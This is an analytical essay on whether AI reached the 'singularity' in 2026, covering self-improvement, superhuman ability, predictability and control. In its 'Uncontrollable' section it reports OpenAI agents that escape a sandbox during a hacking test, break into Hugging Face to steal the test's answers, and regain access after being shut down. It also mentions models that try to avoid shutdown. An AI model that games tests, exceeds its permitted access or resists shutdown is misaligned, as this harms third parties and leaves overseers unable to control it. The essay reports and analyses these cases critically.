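Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent vastly more on research. By one estimate, the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad uses this against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that computers' capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. Bostrom concluded that smarter designers would double it faster. But if the effort was growing all along, smarter designers might only maintain the old pace.

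Bottlenecks are a separate problem, because any part of the research that can't speed up limits the whole. AlphaEvolve's 23% gain shrank to 1% because the rest of Gemini's training took as long as before. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly calculates that, for whole companies, speeding up engineering 1.6 times speeds up AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one of the inputs.

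Thorstad also argues that better hardware has led to disappointingly small gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times in 50 years, but computers did not become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains. This is his least convincing objection, because it depends on the units used to measure progress. A steady rise on a chess rating scale took computers from losing to amateurs to beating the world champion, which is hard to call a small change.

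Readers of Harris's summary replied to the other objections. One pointed out that standard economic models already assume strongly diminishing returns and still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace most human labour and the proceeds can pay for more AI. Another argued that bottlenecks are not independent, since a company short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as decisive, and asks for an argument strong enough to overcome those reasons.

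The events of 2026 supply part of such an argument. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

However, Thorstad also disputes Chalmers's argument that a more intelligent designer builds proportionately better systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replied that the example shows such returns at one point in history, whereas an explosion needs them at every stage. METR's result also covers only one stage. It shows that AI can help roughly double the pace of AI research, but the explosion that Thorstad doubts would take many more rounds of improvement.

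### Whether research returns are high enough

The disagreement about diminishing returns comes down to one number. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls it *r* and estimates it as follows:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much work as the last one, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the next three would take about 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last one and so twice as long, and the first three would take 6, 12 and 24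 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

When r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and when r is below 1, growth dies out. Real growth would still stop at some physical limit. The need for chips to run experiments, which the example leaves out, would also slow growth.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. At 1.2, progress would accelerate, but gradually at first. Each doubling would take about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so the doubling time would halve after six doublings.

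The usual method may also overestimate r. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large runs 4 times as efficient. Companies have been enlarging their runs every year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from using more chips. In an explosion driven by software alone, the stock of chips would barely grow, so that part of the progress would disappear. Davidson guesses that the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, but he can't be sure without their unpublished data.

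### July and December

| Kind of self-improvement | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-editing | In experiments, not in the main commercial models | The same |
| Assisted development | Yes, on a large scale | Yes, on a larger scale |
| Autonomous research | Only within problems that people set and scored | Still no complete cycle without people |
| Compounding | Possible, but nobody had shown it | One clear speed-up, not yet a series |

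Compounding is hardest to judge for July. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave this estimate with less certainty, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So it is quite possible that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's AI research ten days before the podcast came out.

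People outside the company had little reason to think so at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that a feedback loop had begun and listed other explanations for a jump in the capability of Anthropic's models earlier in the year. Anthropic might have been catching up, or it might have trained an unusually large model, which would bring gains sooner, but only once.

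By November the evidence was stronger. Anthropic said in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. But progress could double in speed once and then continue at the new speed. To compound, it would have to double in speed again, and AI would have to cause that doubling too.

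Autonomous research was still some way off in December, even on the companies' optimistic schedules. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Riemer and Peter were therefore right that the self-improvement in Good's argument had not arrived in July, but the reason was that people still chose the problems and the work stopped without them, not that the weights were frozen. Altman's gradual sense requires only that AI assist development enough to change the pace of research, and at least one company was probably close to that in July. That company was Anthropic, however, and its internal estimates were not public when Altman spoke.

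## Superhuman, unpredictable, uncontrollable: the other three conditions

No self-improving machine existed in July 2026, but the other three conditions could still have been met without one. People could build a superhuman AI themselves, one generation at a time, and they could lose control of an AI that isn't especially clever.

### Superhuman

Machines have long outperformed people at single tasks. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division, and IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The classical sense requires much more. Good's machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, and the usual definition of superintelligence requires surpassing people in nearly all fields. An AI therefore meets the condition only if it is better than people even at most of its weakest tasks.

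AI's strongest field in 2026 was mathematics. The results that impressed people in July concerned conjectures most of the public had never heard of. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A known formula estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far the estimate can stray from the true count.

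The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians checked the proof with several programs the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Sanders notes that these weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics, so generations of specialists must have missed them.

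The Riemann hypothesis had gone unproven for 167 years, so the proof is good evidence of superhuman ability, but that ability may belong to Alpöge and Claude as a team. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search. He started in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Vinge's definition would allow for such a team. The definition that Altman's critics used requires a superhuman machine, and nobody has shown that Claude could have found the proof without a skilled mathematician.

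AI models also still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The set consists of 136 original questions, each with three close variants.

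On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets every answer right when it tries each of the four questions in a group four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The drop looks worse than it is because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only about 85% of the time.

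People might well do worse by the same standard. Four people each answered the original question in every group, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and were right 90.8% of the time. So the best models beat the average person on a single try, even though the selection of questions favoured people. The researchers chose original questions that at least one model from the spring had got wrong, then kept only the groups whose original question at least three of the four people had solved. Some of the human errors were probably careless, since the typical answer took about a minute. But the exam gives little reason to think that people are still better than the best AI at easy questions in general.

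It gives a much better reason to think that people and AI are good at different things. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the hardest kinds of question for the models and among the easiest for people. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were hard for one tended to be easier for the other. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models as a whole got the other three variants right nearly every time.

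### Whether people and machines share a scale

Riemer and Peter object to the word "surpass." They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from being a living body, which learns by acting in the world and has goals because it must eat, sleep and belong. A language model has no body and no needs. It has trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes and drafts contracts better than nearly anyone, but it is hopeless at some things any child can do. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute," because people and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale.

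The exam results support their description. If intelligence were a single quantity, and people and AI differed only in how much they had, both should find the same kinds of questions hard.

But Good's definition requires the machine to outdo people in every activity, compared one at a time, so it doesn't need a ladder of intelligence. A student who gets better marks than another in every subject is the better student, however much weight the school gives to each subject. The weights matter only if each student is ahead in some subjects, as people and AI each were in 2026. That is why it seemed pointless to ask which was more intelligent. The question would have a clear answer if AI overtook people in the activities where it was behind. Riemer and Peter make comparisons of this kind themselves when they say that AI "already vastly exceeds us at some tasks."

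Their objection is also too strong, because it would make Altman's claim fail in any year, whatever AI could do. If it makes no sense to say that AI has surpassed people, it also makes no sense to say that it hasn't yet.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers can score AI only on work that someone can set and mark. Mathematics with a proof checker is the ideal case. Deciding which research problem deserves the next five years is also intellectual work, but there is no answer key to mark it against. An AI could come first on every existing test and still be worse than people at many things that nobody has measured. This is a reason to be cautious about calling an AI superhuman in general, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless.

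Good's mechanism does not require the whole list. An AI that miscounted coffee mugs but was better than people at every part of AI research could still set off an intelligence explosion. In December, AI was weak at choosing research directions, so it was not at that level.

In July, AI was superhuman at some programming and mathematics but clearly not in nearly all fields. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google launched four days before the podcast came out, later answered 84% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try, below the human figure. It was one of Google's fast models, and the best models of that month would probably have scored higher. By December, the list of superhuman abilities was much longer and included some of the hardest work in mathematics. AI still did not meet the condition, because it was not superhuman at research judgment or visual perception, but famous unsolved problems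 no longer served as counterexamples.

### Unpredictable

Vinge came to this condition through wanting to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected his attempt at a similar story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes the anecdote and explains the reasoning behind it.

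To predict exactly what a smarter mind will do, a person has to work out the best action, and anyone who can do that is already as smart in that respect. If someone could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, they could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Vinge extended this argument from single actions to history. Once superhuman minds make the important discoveries and decisions, people can't foresee the future that depends on them. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future."

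The step from unpredictable actions to unpredictable history is the weak one. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose a person assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. He is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he suspects that it is stronger than he realised, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So he knows something about how the game will end that he could not work out from his probabilities for single moves alone.

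Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences. A friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns, but he can confidently predict that they will arrive at the airport.

He also says that to make that prediction, he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, is good enough at planning a route and knows the city. For a superhuman AI, the goal is the hard part to know, because nobody can yet check an AI's goals as confidently as the aim of chess, which is fixed and public. And if two copies of Deep Blue play each other, nobody can predict the winner just from knowing that both are programmed to win. Several superhuman AIs working for rival companies would be more like that game than like Deep Blue against a person.

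The chess reply refutes the claim that people can know nothing about a smarter mind, but it doesn't show that they can know enough to be safe. A passenger who knows the destination still can't be sure that the driver will stop at red lights, and other people on the road may care more about that than about where the car is going.

How far ahead people can predict AI is partly an empirical question. If the unpredictability condition held, forecasts about AI should fail at shorter and shorter range. In June 2025, Altman forecast that AI would produce novel insights in 2026, and it did. This is evidence against the condition, but it is weak because the forecast looked only about a year ahead, Altman runs a company that was trying to make it come true, and it was so broad that proving either a modest lemma or the Riemann hypothesis would have satisfied it. He also thought that robots able to do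 tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027, but it is too early to check that.

The things he declined to predict may be more informative. In 2025 he found it hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035. In December 2026, Sanders reports, he said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029. These were casual remarks about slightly different questions, but they suggest that how far ahead he felt able to predict had shrunk from about a decade to about three years.

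A machine that predicts better than any person might also help people foresee more of the future, at least while they have good reason to trust it.

Vinge also wrote that the world would "pass beyond our understanding," which is a different problem from failing to predict it. The Riemann proof is a small example. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not why, much as a weak chess player can see that Deep Blue has won without understanding its moves. They can be sure of the result only because a proof checker exists, and there is no such checker for an AI's business plan or its advice on foreign policy.

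There is little sign that the unpredictability condition held in July, when a forecast from the year before had just come true. It probably did not hold in December either, though the evidence for it was stronger. Even the head of OpenAI would not say much then about the end of the decade, and he doubted that many experts had foreseen in January what the models could do by the end of the year. But ordinary history has often been that hard to predict. Few people in 1985 foresaw what Europe would look like in 1991, though no superhuman mind caused the changes.

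### Uncontrollable

An AI is out of control when it does things nobody has authorised and nobody is stopping it, whereas it is uncontrollable when people try to stop or redirect it and can't. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 is a clear case of out-of-control AI, and some people took it as a sign of uncontrollable AI.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had turned off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full abilities, and had put them in a closed environment without direct access to the internet. Agents running on the models got out anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and cheated by breaking in to get them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and, as far as it could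 tell, they were not pursuing a larger plan of their own.

OpenAI's later technical report attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, played a smaller part. The report also gives a detailed chronology:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving one another notes on an internal service, and an internal team noticed some of this |
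| 27 June | An alert led staff to the notes and to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the service, shut that copy down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
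| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the prototype and its relatives |
| 25 July | OpenAI ended all training and use of the prototype |
| 29 July | OpenAI found one more version running and shut it down |

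The agents had been on the internet for eleven days when an alert led OpenAI to them. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI ended its work on the prototype on 25 July, the day the podcast came out.

Riemer and Peter regard the incident as "a gross failure of security governance," not as an emerging superintelligence, and they dislike talk of an AI "going rogue" because it shifts blame from the company to the technology. The chronology largely supports them. OpenAI had warnings in May and June, and it restarted its hacking tests the day before the agents got out again. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

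However, poor governance is one way people lose control, so it does not compete with loss of control as an explanation. Riemer and Peter also say that machines are doing "exactly what we built them to do." OpenAI did build a persistent model and ask it to solve a hacking test, but did not ask it to attack another company, and describes the agents' actions as unintended. The agents also got out through previously unknown flaws. Better management could have made these flaws less dangerous but might not have found them.

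### Jackson's test and Ó hÉigeartaigh's

Brian Jackson, the Info-Tech research director, considers escape only part of the test. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the July models had not set their own goals or become able to sustain themselves. They were trying to finish a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still turn them off.

Self-sustenance is the better half of this test. An AI that depends on its makers' computers stops when they cut it off. To sustain itself, it would need computing power that its makers don't control, and probably money to pay for it. The July agents used some outside accounts and services, but there is no sign that they could have kept running after OpenAI shut the models down. Their activity came somewhat closer to sustaining itself on 19 July, when agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain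 access to the company's internal systems. The activity could therefore outlast the agents that started it, even without a plan to survive.

The requirement that an AI have its own goals is less convincing. Riemer and Peter similarly note that an agent's goal has to be stored outside the model, in text that the surrounding software feeds back to it at each step. But an AI can be dangerous while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Nobody told the July agents to get online or collect passwords. They did so as steps towards passing the test, and those steps caused the harm. Altman made much the same argument in 2015 when he warned that a machine might threaten people without hating them. So an AI with no goals of its own would not meet Jackson's requirement, but it could still be impossible to stop.

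Ó hÉigeartaigh's definition concerns AI's effects on civilisation as a whole. One break-in at one company, which both companies then contained, falls far short of that. His "We aren't there yet" came directly after a remark about recursive self-improvement, so his verdict rests partly on that condition, which was the one most clearly unmet. He preferred Hassabis's phrase about the foothills.

The shutdown did not reassure him, though. Al Jazeera asked him about the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July to require AI developers to build in a way to slow or stop their models. He thought it was a good idea but hard to carry out. He said that in tests, the most advanced models often try to avoid being shut down. A more capable model that went unnoticed for several days, as the July agents had, would have "plenty of time" to find a way around a kill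 switch, although models at the time probably could not do this. He wanted developers to combine kill switches with careful monitoring and research into making models accept a shutdown.

For a single system, then, the uncontrollability condition was not met in July, but it came closer to being met than the phrase "OpenAI shut it down" suggests. The company could stop the agents once it knew about them, but it lacked the control that depends on knowing what they are doing. Even after it knew about them, it needed nine more days to find the last version.

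### One system and the course of AI

People could lose control of one AI without losing control of where AI as a whole is going, which is roughly what happened in July. Conversely, every AI might do exactly what its owner wants while competition between the owners takes AI in a direction none of them would have chosen. The classical sense of "singularity" is mainly about the direction of AI as a whole, since Vinge was writing about the end of the human era, not about security incidents.

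People were still making decisions in the months after the podcast, when two companies chose to slow down in the middle of an expensive race. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped, and at the end of November Amodei delayed a stage of training for Anthropic's next model.

This is evidence of control, and it concerns work inside the companies, where much of the danger is. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was never meant for public release, and it did its damage during a test, so withholding it from the public would not have prevented that damage. But both companies' decisions were only delays, and neither company gave up building smarter models.

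Vinge would not have given much weight to either decision. He argued that even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it," progress would continue, because the advantages of automation are so compelling that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first." Altman's complaint that OpenAI's pause had put it at a disadvantage fits this argument well. So does what happened in 2023, when, according to Al Jazeera, Musk and others backed a call for a six-month halt to AI development and the companies carried on.

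But declining to stop doesn't show that people are unable to stop. As Riemer and Peter point out, training a better model takes tens of thousands of specialist chips and an enormous amount of energy. A government that wanted to prevent it could inspect the large buildings that house the chips and cut off their power. Withdrawing models that anyone can download would be much harder, because nobody can recall the copies. Agreement between rival governments would be harder still. Those are familiar political obstacles, and governments have sometimes overcome such obstacles, as when they limited nuclear testing.

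Altman's own position in December implies that people can still change the course of AI. According to Sanders's report, he told his interviewers that he cared more about "people continuing to thrive and be in control of the future" than about moving fast, and "continuing" implies that people are in control now. His proposals for shared limits would also be pointless if the companies could no longer slow down.

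The commentator Szczerba, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, thinks Altman may be right about a gentler singularity but sees "no evidence that machines have entered a runaway cycle beyond human control." That was true in July and remained true in December. The same article quotes a more useful sign to watch for, autonomy "increasing faster than their controls." In July, autonomy was ahead of controls at OpenAI, at least for eleven days. The company has since tightened its containment and monitoring, but its models have also become more capable, and there is no agreed way to measure whether the controls or the capabilities are growing faster.

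## Was it only a claim about a word

No AI had met the classical conditions when Altman made his claim in July 2026. He may therefore have said something false about AI, or something true in misleading words. Business Standard, an Indian financial newspaper, and several other commentators concluded instead that he had made a claim about a word and not about a new capability. Their argument has four premises:

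1. "Singularity" has an established meaning: a self-improving superintelligence that people can neither predict nor control.
2. In July 2026, nothing met the conditions in that meaning.
3. Altman did not announce a new capability.
4. He was using the word in a different sense.

The second and third premises are sound and the other two need some revision, but the conclusion doesn't follow even if all four are true.

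### How the press defined the word

Riemer and Peter wrote as though "singularity" had one precise meaning. If that meaning were well established, journalists explaining the word that summer should have given roughly the same one. The table shows the first explanation in each of seven news stories, including Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*.

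| Story | First explanation | Conditions included |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and the rapid progress that follows may be hard to control | Self-improving, uncontrollable |
| Al Jazeera | AI surpasses human intelligence and becomes harder and harder to control | Superhuman, uncontrollable |
| Axios | Machines begin to speed up their own evolution | Self-improving |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses people | Superhuman |
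| Live Science | People can no longer predict how the technology will advance | Unpredictable |
| The Week | People can't keep up with how quickly AI improves itself | Self-improving, arguably unpredictable |
| Tom's Hardware | Each machine designs a better successor, and human intelligence falls behind | Self-improving, superhuman |

None of these explanations includes all four conditions, and no condition appears in all seven. Some of the stories added more further down, but a reader of only the openings could not have worked out what was supposed to have happened. The confusion already existed in 2023, when Axios' *The singularity is here, again* described believers in the singularity as expecting self-improving AI more powerful than humankind. Some of them thought it would end in extinction, while others looked forward to merging with machines and becoming immortal.

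In all seven explanations, machines surpass people in some respect. None of them describes people, AI and money speeding one another up for years while daily life feels normal. The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is all the critics need. The word has several related, established meanings, and the one in Altman's 2025 essay is not the first that journalists think of.

Several of the stories also attributed the definition to Altman. ABC News did so twice, first when it described what he "claims" and again when it reported that "the milestone, known as the singularity," promises great benefits, "Altman said." The Week presented its definition as something Altman "believes." Al Jazeera took its definition from science fiction films and then wrote that he had declared "that this moment has come." Tom's Hardware wrote that he was "invoking" the definition that Good set out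 and Vinge named. None of the four stories quotes him using the definition it attributes to him.

Altman had not defined the word, so the journalists had to define it for their readers, and a definition close to Good's or Vinge's was a reasonable choice. But they should have said that the definition was theirs, not his. Much of the public argument that followed was about whether AI could improve itself or escape control, and Altman had not said that it could.

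### Which sense Altman was using

Altman's remark about the lunch table counts against the fourth premise. He said "now we're actually in the moment that we used to talk about," which suggests he meant the same thing he and his colleagues had meant then. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, those conversations were about superintelligent AI. In 2015 Altman was also writing about a machine that might suddenly become far more capable than people. If he was using the word in that sense in July, he was making a false claim, not redefining the word.

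The evidence on the other side is stronger. Altman's 2025 essay described a gradual singularity at length, and seven weeks before the podcast came out he still placed the decisive stage of self-improvement in the future. He would have had to contradict himself to mean the classical sense. But he may not have had any exact sense in mind. He made the remark in conversation, during a long interview about start-ups, and people often use a word to mean whatever others mean by it without working out what that is.

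Marcus tried to make the question unnecessary by showing that the claim was false in every sense. He went through four definitions:

- technology growing beyond human control;
- people merging with AI through brain implants;
- a future that nobody can see into;
- Good's ultraintelligent machine.

He found that AI in July met none of them. For Good's definition, he used ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and drafting a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. He judged that AI could do two at most, but that was before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the count might be a little higher now.

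"No matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet," Marcus concluded. This is a good strategy, because showing that a claim is false in every sense removes the need to find the right one. But his list leaves out the gradual sense, and he mentions the 2025 essay only to complain that Altman contradicts himself in it. His only evidence that bears on the gradual sense is that employers had boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This suggests that AI was changing ordinary businesses less than the boasts implied, but it is little evidence of how fast AI was speeding up AI research.

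### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if all four premises are true, using "singularity" in a new sense didn't turn Altman's claim into a claim about the word. On those premises, he announced nothing new and used the word for a slow transformation in which AI, people, money and machines speed one another up. His sentence then means that such a transformation is under way. That is a claim about laboratories, investors and data centres, and it would be false if, for example, AI barely sped up research.

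If the fourth premise is false, the conclusion fails in a different way, because Altman was then using the word in its classical sense and made a false claim about AI. In either case, his claim was about more than a word.

The third premise adds less than it seems to. A doctor who reviews several months of test results and diagnoses diabetes has no new result to report, but her diagnosis is still right or wrong. Altman did something similar when he looked back over a year of published results and gave them a name. People had made the same assumption about his essay a year earlier. Fortune reported in June 2025 that many readers speculated about what new development had led him to write it, while others accused him of shameless hype. Few seem to have considered that he was describing what was already in plain view.

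The critics could make a better argument for a more modest conclusion. Everything Altman said about AI's abilities was public before the podcast came out, so the only new thing in the headlines was the label. That is true, and a fair complaint about the news coverage. But to show that the disagreement itself was only about a label, the critics would also need the premise that they and Altman agreed on all the facts.

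### Banning the word

Philosophers have a test for this. It starts from a story by William James about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. James's companions argued about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

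In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some expression means, and partly verbal when the parties also disagree about the facts. To find out which it is, he suggests barring the expression and asking the parties to state what they still disagree about. If they can find something, and settling it would help settle the original question, the dispute was not just about the word. In the argument over whether Pluto is a planet, for instance, it is hard to find any remaining disagreement once nobody may say "planet".

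When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers replaces the disputed word with a numbered word for each side's definition. Here, singularity₁ is the classical sense and singularity₂ is the gradual one. Altman and his critics agree that singularity₁ had not happened by July 2026, since he wrote in 2025 only that people were close to building superintelligence. They can still disagree about whether singularity₂ had happened.

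How much they disagree depends on the critic. The commentator Szczerba accepted that a gentler singularity might already be under way, so he has little left to dispute with Altman. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, disagrees more. He told Live Science that AI improving mainly through its own coding is "certainly a thing slowly arriving," but added that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. He accepts that the process exists but denies that it is remarkable. Marcus would probably deny singularity₂ as well. Chalmers points out that the same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another, as Altman's did.

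Without the word, the main questions that remain are these:

| Question | Altman | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up technology far more than earlier tools did? | Yes, through several loops that had started by 2025 | Crowcroft: the process is slow, and tools have always improved tools |
| Can people stop it? | Probably not, in 2017; by December 2026 he was proposing shared limits | Marcus: yes, and they don't mainly because of greed |
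| Will the change be gentle? | It will feel manageable | Mowshowitz: only until superintelligence exists |
| When will superintelligence arrive? | In 2024, perhaps in "a few thousand days," which means 2030 to 2032 | Marcus: most likely not this decade |

The sides are closer on two of these questions than their headlines suggest. Altman's proposal for limits makes sense only if people can still slow the process down, as Marcus says they can. If Altman still held his 2024 estimate, the two would hardly disagree about the date of superintelligence. The disagreements about how strong the feedback is and whether it will stay gentle are real, and they don't depend on the word "singularity".

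On the first question, Tom's Hardware argues that an intelligence explosion should produce much more capability for each unit of computing, whereas OpenAI's costs were going up. The company's spending on running its models rose fourfold in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%. This is the right kind of evidence, but these figures don't show what Tom's Hardware concludes from them, because total spending goes up when more people use the models or use them for longer tasks. Testing whether capability was getting cheaper would require comparing the cost of the same task from one year to the next.

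People can also agree on facts and draw different conclusions from them. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, described exponential curves to Live Science almost exactly as Altman had in his essay, but he concluded that their steepness is no reason to think the present is special and that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point in an interview quoted by The Week, comparing the singularity to drifting over a black hole's event horizon while everything still seems the same. If they are right, nobody could have been certain in July that the singularity had begun. Altman's critics could still show that it had not, by pointing to a condition that had not been met. Seth, for example, insisted that the singularity "has got to be good at everything," and AI was not.

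### A test in the bond market

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes economist Basil Halperin's way to test one part of the dispute without any contested word. Halperin, of the University of Virginia, looks at real interest rates, the return on safe bonds after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises interest rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Altman and Amodei have talked of growth of 5% or 10% a year or more. In the upper part of that range, Halperin would expect real rates near 10%.

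They were nowhere near that in September 2026. Real rates had climbed three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributed part of the rise to spending on data centres, which was about 2% of GDP. But the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in a paper that long-term Treasury yields have fallen on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases, and have stayed down for weeks. Halperin thinks the models, if anything, disappointed investors. He forecasts a dot-com boom "twice as fast and twice as hard" over the next five years.

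Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors may be as wrong about AI as anyone else. Rates also wouldn't react much to a transformation that took several decades to spread through the economy, so low rates are compatible with a very gradual singularity. The test is still useful because Altman and a critic could agree beforehand on what a given rate would mean.

Some of the disagreement may not be about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes the American philosopher's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two people planning dinner together may know exactly what each restaurant is like and still disagree about where to go, because one wants music and the other wants quiet. Altman had waited for the singularity his whole life. Someone who shared all his forecasts might still think the benefits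 were not worth the risk, and no definition of the word would settle that disagreement.

### Musk, Hassabis and Huang

Several executives, including Altman, used such words in 2026, but they were not all saying the same thing. Musk gave a reason for his claim. "AI is already superhuman at many things," Axios quotes him as writing. "We are in the Singularity." The first sentence is true, but the second follows from it only under a weaker definition than any in the table of press explanations, since a calculator is already superhuman at arithmetic. Musk would have to say how many things are enough. Marcus, who accuses Altman of "aping" Musk, traces Musk's talk of the singularity back to 2017.

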